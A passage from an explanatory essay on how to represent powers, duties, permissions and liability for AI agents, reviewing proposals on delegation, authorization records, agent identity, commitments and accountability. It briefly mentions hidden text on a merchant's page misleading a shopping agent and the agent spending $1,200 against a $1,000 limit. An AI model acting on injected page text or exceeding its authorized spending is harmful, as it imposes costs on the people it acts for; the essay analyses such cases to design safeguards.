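| Terminate the consignment | O | an active mandate | B's power to sell and O's power to terminate end. |
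| Have B declared bankrupt | C | nothing, but it can happen only once | C gains the power to seize the goods. C's power to bankrupt B and B's power to sell end. |
| Seize | C | B's bankruptcy and the goods | C's power to seize ends. |

Each party starts with the powers it needs for its own actions, except that C cannot yet seize anything. Selling and seizing use up the goods, and terminating uses up the mandate.

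### Three faults

The consignment fails two tests that the design has to pass at every point in the process. Anyone who holds a power or duty must be able to perform the act in question, now or later, and anyone who is able to act now must have a power that covers the act.

| What has happened | B's power to sell | B's duty to sell | Can B still sell? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O instructs B | yes | yes | yes | none |
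| O instructs B, and B sells | yes | no | no | a power B can no longer exercise |
| O instructs B, and C has B declared bankrupt | no | yes | yes | an ability no power covers |
| The same, and C then seizes the goods | no | yes | no | a duty B can no longer meet |
| O instructs B, then terminates the consignment | no | yes | no | a duty B can no longer meet |

In the second row, B keeps its power after the goods have gone because nothing in the policy ends it. This does no harm while B has nothing to sell, but in a longer process the old power might cover the next goods that reach B. In the third row, the bankruptcy ends B's power but leaves the goods on B's shelf and the mandate in place, so B can still hand the goods to a buyer and even has a duty to do so. In the fourth row, C has the goods, but B still owes O a sale. The last row follows from the same table of actions and would hold even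 without a creditor.

Everyone in these stories had the power to do what they did, so nobody misbehaved. The faults come from the order of events, which no single party controls. A program can search for these faults by listing every combination of tokens, powers and duties that the process can reach. The list is finite if the number of tokens in each place is limited.

Passing the first test shows only that an agent might still be able to act, not that it will succeed. After O's instruction, B has a duty it can meet, but O or C can take away the means to meet it before B finds a buyer.

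### Why withdrawing permission leaves the ability

In the model, tokens alone determine which actions can happen, and the policy only updates the list of powers and duties afterwards. Marino and colleagues prove formally that adding or removing policy rules leaves exactly the same sequences of actions possible.

The same holds for P. If E sends a message withdrawing P's permission to buy, P's card details still work. To remove P's ability to pay, E has to cancel the card. To remove P's power to put E in debt, E has to get G to take P off the account. These steps are separate, so a firm that only withdraws permission is relying on P to obey.

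The proof also determines where a designer has to make each repair. Both tests have the form "if A, then B", so the designer has to fix a fault by making A false or B true. For an uncovered ability, this means removing the ability or granting the missing power. If an agent has a power or duty without the matching ability, the designer has to remove the power or duty, or add the ability.

| Fault | Repair by taking something away | Repair by adding something |
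|---|---|---|
| An ability no power covers | Remove the ability, by changing the process | Grant the power, by changing the policy |
| A power or duty its holder cannot use or meet | End the power or duty, by changing the policy | Supply the means, by changing the process |

Marino and colleagues accept only repairs that remove authority or abilities. They argue that adding either needs its own justification, because otherwise a designer might just approve whatever the software happens to allow. This is sensible for an agent with too many tools, but less so for P's missing telephone, where E may want the deliveries confirmed and should supply the telephone.

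They repaired the consignment by hand and left automatic repair to future work. In their version, a sale, a termination or a bankruptcy uses up the mandate, so once one of these happens, the others cannot. Each also ends all the original powers and B's duty to sell. They require that a sale, a termination and a seizure all remain possible, because an empty process would pass both tests but be useless.

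The repaired design is consistent, but it has two odd results. First, after B sells the goods, C can no longer have B declared bankrupt, though a programmer who removes that option from a website cannot stop C from going to court. Second, when C seizes the goods, B's duty to O ends, so O loses the goods and B owes O nothing. In law and in commitment-based systems, a debtor who can no longer perform usually still owes something. A marketplace should therefore replace the impossible duty to sell with a duty to compensate, rather than delete it. Marino and colleagues did not set out to model real consignment law, but a designer who copied their repair would inherit both results.

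### Must a power cover every act?

The test for uncovered abilities is stricter than Hohfeld's scheme, in which most acts need no power. P needs only a liberty to compare prices, because doing so changes nobody's normative relations. The model has powers and duties but no liberties, so the price comparison would count as a fault unless the designer left it out of the net or gave P a "power" to compare prices.

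Marino and colleagues introduce their problem with a person who is legally free to move about a building but is prevented from leaving by barriers. In Hohfeld's terms, that freedom is a liberty, perhaps protected by claims. The formal model can include this freedom only by classifying it as a power.

The model's "powers" work more like permissions under a strict closing rule, which lets an agent do only what somebody has approved. Many security engineers would want this rule for an agent with tools, but it loses the distinction between power and permission. For example, E has forbidden P's $1,200 order, but G's rules make it binding. If the list gives P the power to order, the model reports no fault, despite E's prohibition. If the list does not, the model reports a fault but still applies every change that the policy attaches to an order. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that they do not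 separately determine whether an act without power takes effect. Their model therefore cannot distinguish a forbidden order that binds E from a void one, the distinction that counts-as rules were meant to express.

A designer could fix this without much difficulty by adding permissions to the list as a third type of entry and making the policy's changes conditional on the agent having the power.

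### Delegation, authorization records and identity

Suppose P passes the price comparison to S, a second agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that P give S only the access S needs, such as permission to read product pages, and not access to E's card. A further permission, which the paper calls a meta-permission, would govern which kinds of access P may pass on. In Hohfeld's terms, a meta-permission contains a power, since P uses it to change what S may do.

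The framework would give an agent doing high-stakes work access only for the length of the task. If the agent's reputation suddenly dropped or it behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel its access tokens and those of every agent further down the chain. Cancelling a token removes an ability, so it works where telling an agent to stop might not, but it does not recover anything the agent has already copied. The framework also covers contracts between agents and liability for failures. It is a proposal and not a tested system.

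*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes an authorization record that other parties can check. In a sample record, an agent may place orders with a shop but may not open the shop's administration pages or delegate its own authority. The record caps the value of each transaction, allows 20 requests an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and expires after three months. Anything it does not allow is denied, and a denial overrides a permission.

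Such a record would let M check P's limit before relying on an order. If M can read that P may spend at most $1,000 and ships a $1,200 laptop anyway, M takes the risk knowingly. But the system issues only a signed verdict on whether the record permits an action, and the recipient decides what to do. A "deny" stops an order only if somebody has built software that acts on it. Kroehl works for MolTrust, which runs the system, and the evidence that the system has operated since March 2026 comes from the company.

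M may also want to know who is responsible for P. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a laptop purchase as its example. The agent's owner passes a biometric check and registers the agent on a public blockchain. The agent then gives the merchant a credential listing its permissions, along with a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype and timed it on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. Producing all the proofs for a three-step task took about 163 seconds, and checking the last proof took 93 milliseconds. These times don't measure whether the system prevents misuse. A proof that the right program ran also doesn't rule out a bad purchase, because text hidden on a merchant's page could mislead P even while P runs exactly the code that E registered.

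### Commitments between people and language-model agents

Kroehl's records and Lin and colleagues' credentials mainly cover what an agent may do, but a team also needs to know what its members owe each other. In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) combine a language model with beliefs, desires, intentions and memory, and govern the resulting agents with obligations, prohibitions, permissions and commitments. They planned three checks on each agent. A coding agent, for example, would reject goals that break a norm, such as storing users' private input, and discard forbidden plans, such as writing a password-like key into the code. It would also monitor its own actions and delete users' internet addresses if a faulty tool recorded them.

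The commitments use Singh's form C(x, y, r, u), in which x owes y the result u if r holds. When a team leader says "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", a language model turns this into

C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h)

The formula leaves two points open, although it looks like a faithful translation. The 24 hours could run from the leader's message or from the submission of the pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the promise could cover one change or every later one. If the agent guesses wrong, it will attribute to the leader a commitment she never made. It should therefore show her its interpretation and record the commitment only after she confirms it.

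Dam and colleagues also assign roles differently from Singh's 2013 model. In one of their obligations, the testing agent must check code for privacy leaks, but they list the coding agent as the subject because it expects the check. In Singh's model, the subject is the party that has to comply, so a program that followed his convention would hold the coding agent responsible for a missed check. The norms in Dam and colleagues' work also have no place for a context, so the record does not identify who settles a dispute about the obligation.

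Dam and colleagues had built the core of a single agent but had not yet implemented the reasoning about norms or studied how developers work with the agents.

In Liu's account, an agent has authority to speak for a person only as far as it has access to that person's stored records. This is a reasonable upper limit, because an agent that cannot see a person's budget should not commit that person to a purchase. But access alone does not give an agent authority, just as an accountant may read every file in a firm without having the power to sign a contract for it.

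| Proposal | Normative relations it represents | What its developers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | powers and duties, compared with abilities | nothing beyond one worked example |
| Tomašev and colleagues | permissions, powers to grant them, contractual duties, liability | nothing, as it is a conceptual framework |
| Kroehl | permissions and prohibitions with limits and expiry dates | a running system, on the company's own evidence |
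| Lin and colleagues | permissions, and the link between an agent and its owner | the cost and speed of a prototype |
| Dam and colleagues | commitments, obligations, prohibitions, permissions | no norms yet, only the core agent built |
| Liu | commitments between the people agents act for | how a model treats incoming claims, not the protocol |

A marketplace that combined all six would still need a rule of its own to settle whether an order beyond P's limit binds E.

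### Explicit norms or learned ones

These proposals assume that somebody should write an agent's norms down. Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that the alternative, letting a language model learn social norms from its training text and adding instructions in ordinary language, is not enough.

They object first that a language model's past conduct does not guarantee its future conduct. An agent asked to book flights for a conference might choose a return flight after the last session one time, and a cheaper one on the morning of that session the next time. A bad booking can be worse than none, because other agents may act on it before the user notices, and someone then has to find and undo every later step.

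Their second objection concerns messages in natural language. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor and has an assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant should check the information it already has rather than contact the visitor and explain who wants to know. Older agent languages could use different message types for a request to check existing information and a request to contact the visitor, but an ordinary question leaves the choice to the model.

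Dignum and Dignum argue that norms matter most when people break them. For example, almost everyone accepts that a man may speed when he is driving his partner to hospital to give birth. Dignum and Dignum think such violations are too rare and varied for a model to learn from data, and that the data comes mainly from Western societies. They propose starting with a conventional agent that has explicit goals and norms, and letting a language model handle particular parts of the work while the agent checks the results.

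The argument about violations is the weakest of the three. Dignum and Dignum did not test it, and novels, news reports and court judgments contain many excused violations. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, models judged stories about violations more accurately than stories about compliance. Formal rules also have trouble with excuses, as the report of the algae bloom showed. The example of the drive to hospital therefore supports norms that agents can break for a good reason, but not norms written in code.

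Some evidence also suggests that ordinary instructions can work. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a paragraph of plain English about who may cancel a promise was nearly enough for the strongest model, though not for weaker ones.

A better justification for explicit norms is that other parties need them. M cannot inspect P's training, and cannot infer from P's good conduct so far whether the next order will bind E. Both firms need a rule they can read in advance. That rule need not be formal, since G published its rules in ordinary sentences. Formalisation helps with the parts that software must apply thousands of times a day, such as deadlines, balances and who may cancel what. A language model can then handle conversation and unusual cases, where formal rules are weakest.

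### Who owes the duty when an agent errs?

Suppose P has spent $1,200 against its $1,000 limit and somebody has to bear the extra $200. The candidates are P, its user, E, and the company that made P.

Liu summarises the law on who is responsible for an AI agent's acts. American statutes have attributed an automated agent's acts to whoever deploys it since the 1990s, and one describes the agent as "a tool of the person". A United Nations model law of 2024 takes the same approach to newer autonomous systems. The European Union's AI Act places all its obligations on people and organisations, and an earlier proposal to make AI systems legal persons failed after broad opposition from experts. Lin and colleagues also conclude that an agent's owner has to be responsible, because an AI system has no legal status of its own.

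Liu infers that the law has settled the principle and that only the evidence is missing. This is too quick, because a rule that binds E to its contract with M does not determine whether E can recover the $200 from somebody else. That should depend on why P overspent:

- If E's instruction was unclear, E should bear the loss.
- If P ignored a clear limit, E has a good case against P's maker. Lin and colleagues' proof would help here, since it could show that E had not altered the program.
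- If hidden text on M's page misled P, M should not profit from the sale.

Contract law also does not cover people who never dealt with E, such as the owner of a computer that an agent breaks into.

Placing all responsibility on the user also has a drawback. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control over a system is there mainly to take the blame. If E's office manager has to approve 200 purchases a day, her approval of a purchase is poor evidence that she considered it.

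For chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent be liable for everything it takes on, including work it delegates. If S gives P a wrong price, E holds P liable and P seeks recourse from S. At fixed points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. The framework would also require agents to put up a financial stake before starting a task. Since a program has no money of its own, a person or firm has to provide that stake, so calling an agent liable is shorthand for saying that the person or firm is liable.

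P can still have duties in the sense used in normative multi-agent systems, where a norm addressed to P sets the standard by which E judges P's conduct. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) discuss a duty that an agent could perform itself, which is to give an account of what it did. They adopt a three-phase process in which one party reports what it did, the other questions it, and the questioner reaches a judgement. The judgement can lead to several remedies, and in the laptop case different parties could owe them. M could take the laptop back, E could cut off P's access, P's maker could pay the $200, and E could require approval for large orders in future.

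They illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake, in which a robot delivers supplies late because it runs into an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new map. It answers that its norms allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The robot has done nothing wrong, so the operator changes the norm. She also postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often, and a few days later several fail. Her supervisor then asks the operator to account for her actions, and finds that she never consulted a technician.

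Cranefield and Oren also describe a rule by Baldoni and colleagues for agents that are given duties without the tools to carry them out. An agent that joins an organisation is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and before accepting a goal it can state what resources it needs. If it asks for too little and accepts an impossible goal, it is accountable for having presented the goal as possible. Under this rule, P should ask for a telephone before it agrees to confirm deliveries by telephone. If P asks and E refuses, E can hardly blame P for the missing calls.

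Nobody has yet tested agents that take part in the whole process, which Cranefield and Oren propose as a research agenda. A language model's own explanation may be unreliable, so E also needs a record, made while P works, of what P saw, which tools it used and when. How much to record is an open question, because a full log is hard for a person to read and may expose other parties' data. E or P's maker has to decide this before P starts work, since nobody else is in a position to do so.
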